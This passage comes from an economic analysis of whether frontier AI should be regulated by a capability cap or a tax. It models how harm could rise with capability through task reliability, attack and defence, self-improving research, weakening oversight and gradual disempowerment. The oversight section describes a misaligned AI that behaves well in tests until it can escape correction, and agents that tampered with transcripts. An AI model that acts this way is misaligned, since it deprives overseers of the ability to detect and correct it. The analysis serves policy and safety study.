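Pizer also used his model to work out which damage curve would make a recommended policy the best one, a method he calls "revealed belief". In his model, holding emissions constant for fifty years is the best policy only when the curve's exponent is about 8, which requires a well-defined threshold with a clear catastrophe beyond it. People who campaign for stabilising emissions therefore behave as if they believed in such a threshold, although he saw little evidence that one exists and even less of where it might be.

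Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, argued that damage steep enough to justify a cap is also steep enough to justify deep cuts. A government that asks only for shallow cuts therefore implies that it believes damage is fairly flat, in which case it should use a tax. For pollutants that accumulate, they put the dividing line at cuts of about 40 percent, unless the existing stock is small or the benefits and costs of control diverge quickly over time. By this standard, the Kyoto Protocol's fixed quantities were inconsistent with its shallow cuts, which would have reduced global emissions by about 5 percent from their forecast level.

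The 40 percent figure has no meaning for frontier capability, which isn't a slowly accumulating stock, but the form of the argument still applies. Anyone who wants a strict cap on AI capability only slightly below where developers would have stopped anyway needs to explain why damage is steep exactly there. However, supporting such a cap doesn't always imply a belief that damage is steep there. Pizer concedes in a footnote that advocates of stabilisation might accept his damage curve but doubt that companies respond to prices as the model assumes, or reject its discount rate. Similarly, an advocate of capping AI could have no view about slopes and simply think that a pass-or-fail limit is easier to enforce than a tax.

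### When an uncertain threshold is still steep

It would be a mistake to conclude from the smeared kink that uncertainty about a threshold always favours a tax. The slope that counts is the one near the best level of capability, where marginal damage equals marginal value. Call that common value p. For the normal distribution, the expression for f′ gives a slope there of

p(m − q*)/τ².

The loss L no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects how far below the mean the best level lies. With a larger loss, the regulator stops earlier, in the lower tail of the distribution, where each step multiplies a small risk by a large factor.

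When p = 20 and τ = 5, the slope at the best level is 6.7 for a loss of 1,000 and 13.8 for a loss of 100,000. When τ = 15, it is 1.0 for the smaller loss and 4.2 for the larger. If marginal value falls at a rate of 2, widening the spread to τ = 15 makes the tax better for the smaller loss but not for the larger. In that last case, the best level is more than three standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of crossing the threshold there is under one in a thousand. Marginal damage can therefore rise faster than marginal value falls even when a regulator is very unsure where the threshold is and thinks it is unlikely to be near.

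This result depends heavily on the thin tail of the normal distribution, where the density drops faster and faster with distance from the mean. With a uniform distribution, the slope is zero for any loss. The answer therefore depends on the shape of the lower tail of beliefs about T, where there is usually the least evidence. Two regulators who agree on where the threshold most likely is, and on how uncertain it is, could reasonably choose different instruments because they disagree about how quickly the risk falls at lower levels.

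Flat marginal damage can still be high enough that no capability is worth building. If the loss is 100,000 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the right tax is 1,000 per unit. The first unit was worth about 24 to developers in the earlier worked example, so they would build nothing.

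## Mechanisms that would make harm rise steeply

The slope of marginal damage depends on how the probability of serious harm changes as capability grows. The calculations so far have assumed this relationship. At least four mechanisms could make the probability rise quickly: AI systems may become reliable enough to get every step of a long task right, attackers may overtake defenders, AI research may begin to accelerate itself, and people may lose the ability to check and correct what their systems do.

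### Tasks in which every step must succeed

To steal data from a company, an intruder has to get into the network, find passwords, move between machines and copy the data out. A mistake anywhere can end the attempt. If the task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

overall success = p^n.

The table uses 32 steps, the length of a simulated network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models.

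| Reliability of each step | One attempt | One attempt, with one retry per step | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 72.5% | 50.3% |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 92.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.98 | 52.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

In a single attempt, raising the reliability of each step from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 1.5 percentage points to overall success, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 20. Someone who tested only the individual steps would see the same small improvement in both cases.

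Part of this steepness comes from the choice of scale, since p cannot rise above 1. Another reasonable scale counts how many times the failure rate has halved. On that scale, overall success climbs from 10 to 90 percent in about four and a half halvings, whether the chain has 32 steps or 3,200. A longer chain makes the rise start later but no steeper. Marginal damage on this scale increases until overall success reaches about 37 percent, then declines.

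A model's chance of completing a given task could rise from 10 to 90 percent in 18 to 31 months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this horizon has doubled every four to seven months. If errors are equally likely at every moment of a task, each doubling halves the failure rate, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes four and a half halvings. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts the horizon at about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours in 2026, which is more than ten doublings.

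When the independence assumption fails, overall success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. If a system attempting a 32-step task averages 0.95 per step, but achieves 0.99 against half of its targets and 0.91 against the others, it completes 39 percent of its attempts, twice what the formula gives for a uniform 0.95. Such correlation flattens the curve. In the extreme case, where a system gets either every step right or none, overall success equals the per-step rate p. A single hard step instead makes overall success lower than the formula gives. If 31 steps succeed 99.9 percent of the time and one succeeds 20 percent of the time, the average reliability is 0.974, for which the formula gives 43 percent, but the system completes only 19 percent of its attempts. Almost all further progress then depends on the hard step, and harm rises steeply only if ability at that step rises steeply.

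If a system can retry failed steps, harm rises steeply at lower levels of reliability. With one retry per step, a reliability of 0.90 becomes 0.99, and most of the rise happens between 0.7 and 0.9. The rise is also steeper when measured in halvings of the failure rate. It takes about half as many, because halving the chance of failing once quarters the chance of failing twice. But retries help only if the system can tell that a step has failed and the failure does no lasting damage. An intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second try, so defenders can delay the rise by making failures harder to recover from.

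It is harder to stop an attacker from repeating the whole task. If each attempt works 3 percent of the time, an attacker who has 20 independent targets and needs only one success has a roughly even chance of getting it. A system can therefore be dangerous for harms like this while it still fails at almost every attempt.

### Offence that overtakes defence

Weitzman's examples of a near-kink included the level of offence that just overcomes a given defence. Economists often describe such contests with the formula

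chance that the attack succeeds = A^m/(A^m + D^m)

where A is the attacker's strength, D is the defender's, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. Let m be 10. If the defender is 10 percent stronger, the attack succeeds 28 percent of the time, and if the attacker is 10 percent stronger, it succeeds 72 percent of the time. But if the attacker is already twice as strong, a further 10 percent raises the chance only from 99.90 to 99.96 percent. A small gain therefore matters greatly near parity and very little far from it.

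With m = 1, the same swing in strength near parity moves the chance only from 48 to 52 percent, so harm rises steeply only if the contest is also decisive. Cyberattacks come closest to this when many organisations run the same software, because one flaw then lets attackers into all of them. If hospitals, banks and power companies have different defences, attackers overtake them at different levels of capability and total damage rises more gradually.

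Defenders can use the same models as attackers. If each unit of capability adds α to offence and δ to defence, both measured on a logarithmic scale, the gap between them widens by α − δ per unit. Marginal damage at a given gap is then proportional to α − δ, and the rate at which it rises with capability is proportional to (α − δ)². If defenders gain 80 percent as much as attackers, marginal damage at that gap is a fifth of what it would be with a static defence, and it rises one twenty-fifth as fast. If defenders gain more than attackers, further capability reduces the damage.

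However, defenders also have to install their patches. Suppose an attacker and a defender are looking for the same flaw, each would take 100 weeks on average to find it, and installing a patch takes four weeks. If each side's chance of finding the flaw stays the same from week to week until it succeeds, the attacker gets in before the patch is installed 52 percent of the time. If better models cut both average search times to 10 weeks, the figure rises to 66 percent, and if they cut both to one week, it rises to 99 percent. The attacker gains even though the models help both searches equally, because patching still takes four weeks. With one-week searches, cutting the patching time to under three days would bring the figure back down to 66 percent.

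This is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, includes "societal readiness" measures such as using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. Restricting a powerful model to vetted users can also help if those users include defenders, who then get a head start.

An AI advance that put attackers ahead could keep them ahead for much longer in biology than in cybersecurity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that attack and defence in cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI systems. In biology, AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each person.

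### AI research that feeds on itself

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Whether it would follow depends on whether better AI adds to research faster than further discoveries become harder to make. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, study this balance with a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

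(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ.

For software, A is efficiency, or how much the software achieves with a given amount of computing power, and the left side is the growth rate of A. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort raises the growth rate, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research.

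Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. Whenever r exceeds 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time under this equation, so the equation must stop holding at some point.

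Crossing r = 1 does not itself produce a jump. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 7 percent more when r is 0.8. The first few doublings would take similar amounts of time in both cases, but the tenth would take about half as long as the first if r is 1.2 and nearly twice as long if r is 0.8.

People often compare AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where each fission releases neutrons that cause k further fissions on average. When k is 0.9, one fission leads to about 10 in total, and when k is 0.99, to about 100. When k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it, so a little extra material near the critical point can have an enormous effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar number for AI development. This number is the gain in research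 productivity from an improvement, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives the development process, and divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. Improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

Adding fissile material moves a uranium pile towards the critical point, but adding capability need not do the same for AI. In Burtsev's model, the transition depends on how the research process works and need not occur at any particular level of capability. More researchers or chips can speed up progress without bringing the transition closer, and research can become hard enough to end a period of amplification. Sharing improvements can also cause the transition. If two companies each have a number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, their joint number is 1.1. That is above the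 threshold of 1, so the pair is self-amplifying even though neither company is on its own.

### What the estimates show

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
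| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. The chess estimate of r is a little more than one standard error below 1, so r could easily be above or below 1. Simply dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing would have given 2.4. Each of the other estimates rests on a single figure for long-run progress and a count of people publishing in the field. Erdil and colleagues call the conclusions tentative.

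Later work also tends to put r above 1 for AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress. These estimates come from research done largely by humans, so applying them to full automation assumes that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

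*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three terms to determine whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration: how much research effort improves software efficiency, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and how much greater efficiency improves the model. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The paper sets the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

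The evidence so far suggests that productivity rises about 9 percent per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. Two of them, writing about the paper for METR (2026) in July, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

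Tadepalli's estimate, from late October, is less reassuring about the future, with an explosion in 49 percent of simulated cases. In this model, an explosion needs two kinds of progress. AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. AI must also become more efficient, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The return on each kind of progress must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the spread of automation (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

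The two papers are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI adds to research now, while people still do much of it, and Tadepalli asks where recent trends would eventually lead. They start from similar values for the return to research in terms of efficiency, about 1 and 1.07. With values so close to 1, a modest error in measuring efficiency changes the conclusion about whether an explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

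Several bottlenecks could limit the acceleration. Chan and colleagues point out that training runs can take three months or more, and that experiments need computing power. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software progress alone can't produce an explosion. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training consists of two equally expensive processes, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency, so Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts".

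*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In the paper's simulation, where higher economic output leads to more research, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI fully automates software research and takes over only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

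The time an improvement takes to reach the next generation of systems also limits the pace. In Burtsev's model, if this delay is six months and the reproduction number is 1.2, a small lead in capability can't double faster than about every 1.9 years, however productive the research is. With a reproduction number of 2, it could double every six months. Proposed waiting periods between generations would slow the process by lengthening the delay.

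### Oversight that stops working

People can use an unreliable machine fairly safely as long as they can see what it has done and undo it. Both get harder as AI systems improve. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become more difficult as a system's capabilities further exceed its overseer's, especially when the system works at machine scale and speed. That alone would make harm grow, though perhaps gradually.

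The strongest argument for a sudden change concerns a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system would have reason to cooperate until its overseers could no longer catch and correct it. At that point, the harm it does would go from almost none to possibly unlimited, even if its capability had risen smoothly. Tests would give little warning, because the system would behave well in them for the same reason. The failure would also be hard to repair. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and that people who take less part in AI research could lose the expertise to notice the problem.

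Harm could rise steeply even if AI systems have no hidden goals, because developers rely on several layers of checks. Suppose a dangerous action must get past four independent checks, and each misses 10 percent of such actions. Only one in 10,000 then gets through. If more capable systems produce actions that are harder to judge, and each check misses 50 percent, 625 in 10,000 get through. With a single check, the number would rise from 1,000 to 5,000. Four checks let through far fewer dangerous actions than one in both cases, but the number rises 625-fold instead of fivefold. If the checks share a weakness, more than one in 10,000 gets through at the start, so the rise is less steep.

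A serious objection is that overseers improve too. Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help with oversight, so that people don't have to judge a much more capable system unaided. The relevant gap would then be between a new system and the slightly older ones checking it. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities won't jump while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If they're right, that gap stays manageable. They would also treat the system as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. Some harm remains reversible even when nobody understands what the system did. For example, a deleted database can be restored if the system can't reach the backups.

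The sudden change also requires an unusually patient and consistent system. A system that resists too early gives itself away. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts but failed to hide their attack on the company Hugging Face.

This objection makes a break at one particular level of capability less likely, but it doesn't remove the danger. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem, and a chain of AI overseers works only if every generation checks the next one properly. The chain is more likely to fail as generations are added, and faster research would add them sooner. If each check has a 98 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 82 percent after ten generations and 36 percent after fifty.

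### Sudden in time, gradual in capability

Feedback in AI research makes capability rise faster over time, which doesn't by itself make each further unit of capability more harmful. The two are easy to confuse because

damage added per year = marginal damage × capability added per year.

Suppose marginal damage is 10 per unit of capability at every level, and capability rises by 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Expected damage then grows by 10, 20, 40 and 80. Damage accelerates over time only because capability does. The slope of marginal damage is zero, so a tax of 10 per unit would be right in all four years. Harm could also rise very steeply with capability and still take decades to arrive, if progress were slow.

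Rapid progress can itself cause harm, however. If AI helps defenders as much as it helps attackers, but a year later, attackers always lead by a year's progress. That lead is 1 unit when capability grows by 1 unit a year and 10 units when it grows by 10. Cunningham and colleagues give other examples, including workers who need time to change jobs and institutions that adapt slowly. In these cases harm depends on the rate of progress, so a regulator would need to compare slopes for that rate and decide whether to tax or cap it.

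Feedback can also produce a real jump in the damage curve if nobody can stop it once it starts. Suppose that at a capability of 40, AI research would begin to accelerate and carry capability to 60 before anyone could intervene. If marginal damage is 10 per unit of capability, allowing developers to reach 40 would add 200 to expected damage at once, even though damage rises smoothly with the capability systems have. The regulator would have a strong reason to set a cap below 40, provided it knew the acceleration would start there. If Burtsev is right that the starting point depends on how companies organise their research, limiting the use of AI in research would address this danger more directly than limiting capability.

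## Mechanisms by which harm builds up gradually

Total damage can rise gradually even when each kind of harm jumps suddenly. AI could help people commit fraud, break into hospital computer systems, fake evidence or make poisons, and each of these may become practical at a different level of capability. If those levels are far enough apart, total damage rises almost smoothly, in many small steps.

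### Many thresholds, one smooth curve

Suppose there are fifty routes to harm. Each does damage of 2 once frontier capability passes its own threshold, and the thresholds are 0.2 units apart, so all fifty fit into ten units of capability. Total damage then rises in steps to 100. Marginal damage is zero between steps, but a regulator who can only control capability to the nearest unit would see damage rise by 10 with each unit. On that scale, marginal damage is constant, so its slope is zero.

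A single loss of 100, equally likely to occur anywhere in the same ten units, also gives expected marginal damage of 10 per unit. For a decision made once and in advance, Weitzman's rule therefore favors a tax in both cases. But after five units of capability, the fifty routes have done damage of 50, while the single loss has done either nothing or 100.

One of the two curves is flat because the routes' thresholds are scattered, and the other because the regulator doesn't know where the single threshold is. If the routes' thresholds follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the regulator's uncertainty about each one has variance τ², the expected curve has the same shape as for a single threshold whose location is uncertain with variance σ² + τ². Research can shrink τ but not σ, so better measurement would turn the single-threshold curve back into a step, which favours a cap, but the curve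 for scattered thresholds would still climb gently.

Thresholds are spread out only if the routes to harm depend on different skills and meet different defences. If all fifty routes needed a system that could work unsupervised for a week, their thresholds would cluster. If those thresholds all fell within one unit of capability, marginal damage would be 100 there and zero elsewhere. Many small harms also do not flatten the curve of a large one. The slope of total marginal damage is the sum of the slopes for each route, so one catastrophe causing damage of 10,000 would dominate the curve wherever its probability rose quickly, even if fraud increased smoothly.

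### What small harms teach

In the world with fifty routes, the first unit of capability brings five harms. If they do damage of 20 instead of the expected 10, the regulator learns early that the tax should probably be higher. If defenders also learned enough from the first ten harms to halve the damage from the other forty, total damage would be 60 instead of 100. If all the damage came in a single loss, there would be no earlier harms to learn from.

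As capability advances, marginal damage stays at 10 with the scattered routes but rises after every safe unit with the single loss, as it did for the uniformly distributed threshold earlier. A regulator who could revise the tax would soon treat the two cases differently, even though their expected damage curves started out the same.

Early harms serve as warnings only if people notice them and trace them to AI. A rise in fraud has many possible causes, and a slow loss of skill or political influence may never produce an incident that anyone investigates.

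### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the best-known account of a gradual path to catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the paper's decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes one of these outcomes, typically when a superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. Under its accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

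Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs run separate financial systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

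Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly became a global emergency. The example supports her claim that a crisis can spread everywhere, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since societies did recover from the pandemic. She also responds to the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict, arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor early signs of instability.

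Her two hypotheses describe different causes of catastrophe, and she draws their paths against time rather than capability. A regulator therefore can't read the steepness of marginal damage directly from either one. The accumulative path ends in a sudden collapse, so "accumulative" does not mean "flat".

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs neither a sudden jump in capability nor AI systems that coordinate to seize power. Their argument starts from the fact that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. It then goes roughly as follows:

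1. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions.
2. Companies and governments that keep using people for these roles fall behind those that don't, so most of them switch, including some that would rather not.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them. Employers can ignore workers they don't need, and governments can ignore citizens who contribute little to revenue or security.
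4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in the others. People with less economic power have less political influence, and a culture that AI largely produces may persuade them that handing over more decisions is normal.
5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Irwin and colleagues compare the third step to states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. They overstate the case when they write that most citizens of such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that a government with little need for its people's taxes has less reason to give them a say.

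People may start to lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, argues that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive but their output systematically differs from the values of people working without AI, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people still nominally do it.

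In this argument, the loss builds up over many model releases. Each release makes AI the cheaper choice for a few more tasks, and if one were blocked, competing models would take over the same tasks a little later. If every unit of capability displaced people from about the same number of equally important roles, marginal damage would be roughly constant, which favours a tax. But the last roles may matter more than the first. Workers who can still stop half of an economy have a lot of bargaining power, but they would have almost none once they could stop only a hundredth of it. Marginal damage would then rise towards the end, even if displacement continued at a steady pace.

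### Whether people would notice and respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this argument, guessing that such scenarios are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since well-aligned systems could be less selfish and more competent than people, and suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

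A related objection is that somebody would still own the AI systems and collect the profits, so the likely result would be a few people holding too much power rather than humans holding none. But ownership might not be enough to keep control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. The British monarch still approves every law but has very little say in its contents. However, Parliament's supporters executed one English king and drove another from the throne, which suggests that transfers of power can include sudden breaks even when they take centuries.

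Some critics hope everyone could have a personal AI representative to defend their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies can design their AIs to share information and strategies, while millions of personal AIs with different aims would struggle to act together. This is a real weakness, but unions and political parties have long helped people with different aims act together, and AI could make them better at it.

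The most important disagreement for the slope of marginal damage is about whether people would respond in time. If they can easily reverse each loss of influence, gradual disempowerment adds little to expected damage at any level of capability. But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that the process is "gradual" relative to scenarios of sudden takeover and could take only a handful of years.

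In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both underestimate resistance to AI. He reads them as assuming that feedback loops only reinforce the danger, that the public is passive, and that AI spreads at roughly the same pace everywhere. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who won rules on the use of AI. Resistance could keep harm from growing, but it could also cause abrupt harm if fear of advanced AI led to revolt or war before those systems existed. The timing of that harm would depend more on politics than on AI capability, so a cap at a particular capability level would be a poor defence against it.

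### Access, safeguards and adaptation

A powerful model that a company keeps on its own servers may do less harm than a weaker one that everybody uses. The reason is visible in a simple formula:

harm per year = N × u × h(q) × (1 − s) × (1 − v)

Here N is the number of people with access to the system, u is how many times a year each of them uses it, and h(q) is the expected external damage per use if nothing prevents it. Safeguards stop a share s of the damage, and society's adaptation prevents a share v of the rest. Suppose a frontier model has 10,000 vetted users and safeguards that stop 90 percent of the damage. An older model is half as dangerous per use but has 10 million users and no working safeguards. If people use both equally often, and society has adapted equally to both, the older model does 5,000 times as much harm.

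This comparison fails for harms that the older model can't help with at all. For those harms, h is zero until the frontier reaches some level, and wide access to weaker models makes no difference.

Safeguards and adaptation that stop the same share of damage at every level of capability reduce both the height and the slope of marginal damage by that share. In the earlier worked example, marginal damage on the steep curve rose by 8 per unit of capability and marginal value fell by 2, so a cap was better than a tax. Safeguards that stopped 90 percent of the damage at every level would cut the damage slope to 0.8, and a tax would be better. If the safeguards worked less well on more capable systems, the slope would be greater than 0.8.

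Growing use can make marginal damage rise with capability. If the number of users and the damage per use both rise in proportion to capability, total harm rises with the square of capability, so marginal damage increases steadily even though neither trend accelerates. People also keep using a system for years after its release. When harm comes from reliance accumulated over decades, marginal damage is nearly flat over a short regulatory period because, as with carbon dioxide, each period adds little to the accumulated total, unless that total is already close to a tipping point.

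How long a dangerous capability stays limited to a few developers depends largely on how quickly open-weight models match the frontier. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. Jedlička counts Meta's Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models among the open families close to the frontier. Suppose society removes half of its remaining vulnerability to a new capability every six months. If open models match the frontier after six months rather than eighteen, half of the vulnerability is left when the capability becomes available to everyone, instead of an eighth, and the harm is four times as large.

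A cap on frontier capability doesn't stop this spread. Open models can keep improving until they reach the cap, so harm can keep rising while the frontier stays fixed. The cap does give society more time to adapt before the next advance. But when harm depends mainly on use, a charge on use addresses the cause more directly. Irwin and colleagues propose one such charge, a token tax, partly as an answer to gradual disempowerment. They want governments to pass it while those governments still have an incentive to protect citizens.

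Different countries may also reach their limits at different times. Jedlička expects AI to spread at several speeds and thinks the European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses. Such differences would make total harm worldwide rise more gradually, as long as a crisis in one country didn't spread to others.

### Gradual over the years, sudden in capability

Expected damage can jump at a particular level of capability even when the harm itself builds up slowly. Suppose that at a capability of 40, AI becomes cheaper than people for most office work. Offices take twenty years to switch, and the switch causes external damage of 5 a year. If nobody can stop the switch once the systems exist, the step that takes the frontier to 40 commits society to total damage of 100, or about 62 at a discount rate of 5 percent, so expected damage jumps at 40 before any of the harm has occurred.

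If governments can slow or reverse the switch, crossing 40 at the frontier commits society to much less. Rules about adoption, such as requiring human staff in certain roles, could then prevent the damage without limiting what AI systems can do elsewhere. Whether slow harm supports a cap on the frontier therefore depends heavily on how much control people keep over existing systems.

### When small harms set each other off

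The fifty routes added up to a smooth curve because their thresholds were independent. In Kasirzadeh's account, collapse happens because the thresholds are linked. She argues that each disruption makes society less able to withstand the next, so a level of capability that was harmless in a stable society becomes dangerous in a weakened one.

To see how much this matters, let each harm lower all the remaining thresholds by r units of capability. The thresholds were 0.2 units apart, so the gap between one harm and the next shrinks to 0.2 − r, and

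marginal damage = 2/(0.2 − r).

| Fall in the other thresholds after each harm (r) | Marginal damage per unit | Capability at which all fifty harms have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 2.7 |
| 0.18 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | all at once | 0.2 |

If each harm lowers the remaining thresholds by a small amount r, damage only climbs faster. But as r approaches 0.2, small changes in it have very large effects, and at 0.2 the first harm sets off all the others. A regulator who knew every threshold but had only a rough estimate of r couldn't tell whether damage would rise gradually or all at once. If each harm instead prompts defences that raise the remaining thresholds by 0.2, marginal damage falls to 5.

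Social behaviour can tip in the same way. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in 1978 imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot without encouragement, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the second person instead needs to see two rioters, only the first person riots. The two crowds have almost identical thresholds and would be hard to tell apart in a survey of attitudes.

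People who expect gradual disempowerment also expect thresholds. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), one research priority in Kulveit and colleagues' work is to find the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

Irreversibility is one plausible reason that harm could rise sharply at a particular point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Suppose losing influence causes 1 unit of harm per year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a loss that people reverse after five years causes about 4.3 units of harm in total, and a permanent loss causes 20. Even if influence declined at a steady rate, the total harm would more than quadruple when the last means of recovery disappeared.

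### Two simulated tipping points in human dependence

Two models from 2026 calculate where dependence on AI might tip. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow human capability H, the share of tasks that people delegate D, and AI capability K, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Human capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

People learn by doing the tasks they haven't delegated, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The small constant ε lets somebody with no skill start again, but very slowly. Delegation grows when AI is better than people, and grows faster when others are delegating too.

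In simulations with many individual agents, people keep more than 80 percent of their capability as long as K stays below 0.80. They keep 59 percent at a K of 0.85, 16 percent at 0.90 and less than 5 percent at 0.95. Capability falls most steeply at a K of about 0.85, and varying the assumptions moved this point between 0.82 and 0.92. Taken at face value, these results show damage rising very steeply over a narrow range of K, which would support a cap just below that range.

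The frontier has already passed that range by the paper's measure. Park and colleagues define K as the average ratio of a model's score to an expert's on four tests, including medical and bar exams. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the model were right and these scores measured the relevant ability, nearly all the loss would already be on its way, so further frontier capability would add almost no damage of this kind and a cap on frontier capability would come too late. Practice would still help. In the simulations, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more capability than the baseline. However, a good exam score doesn't show that a system can replace a doctor or a lawyer, so the relevant K may be much lower than these figures.

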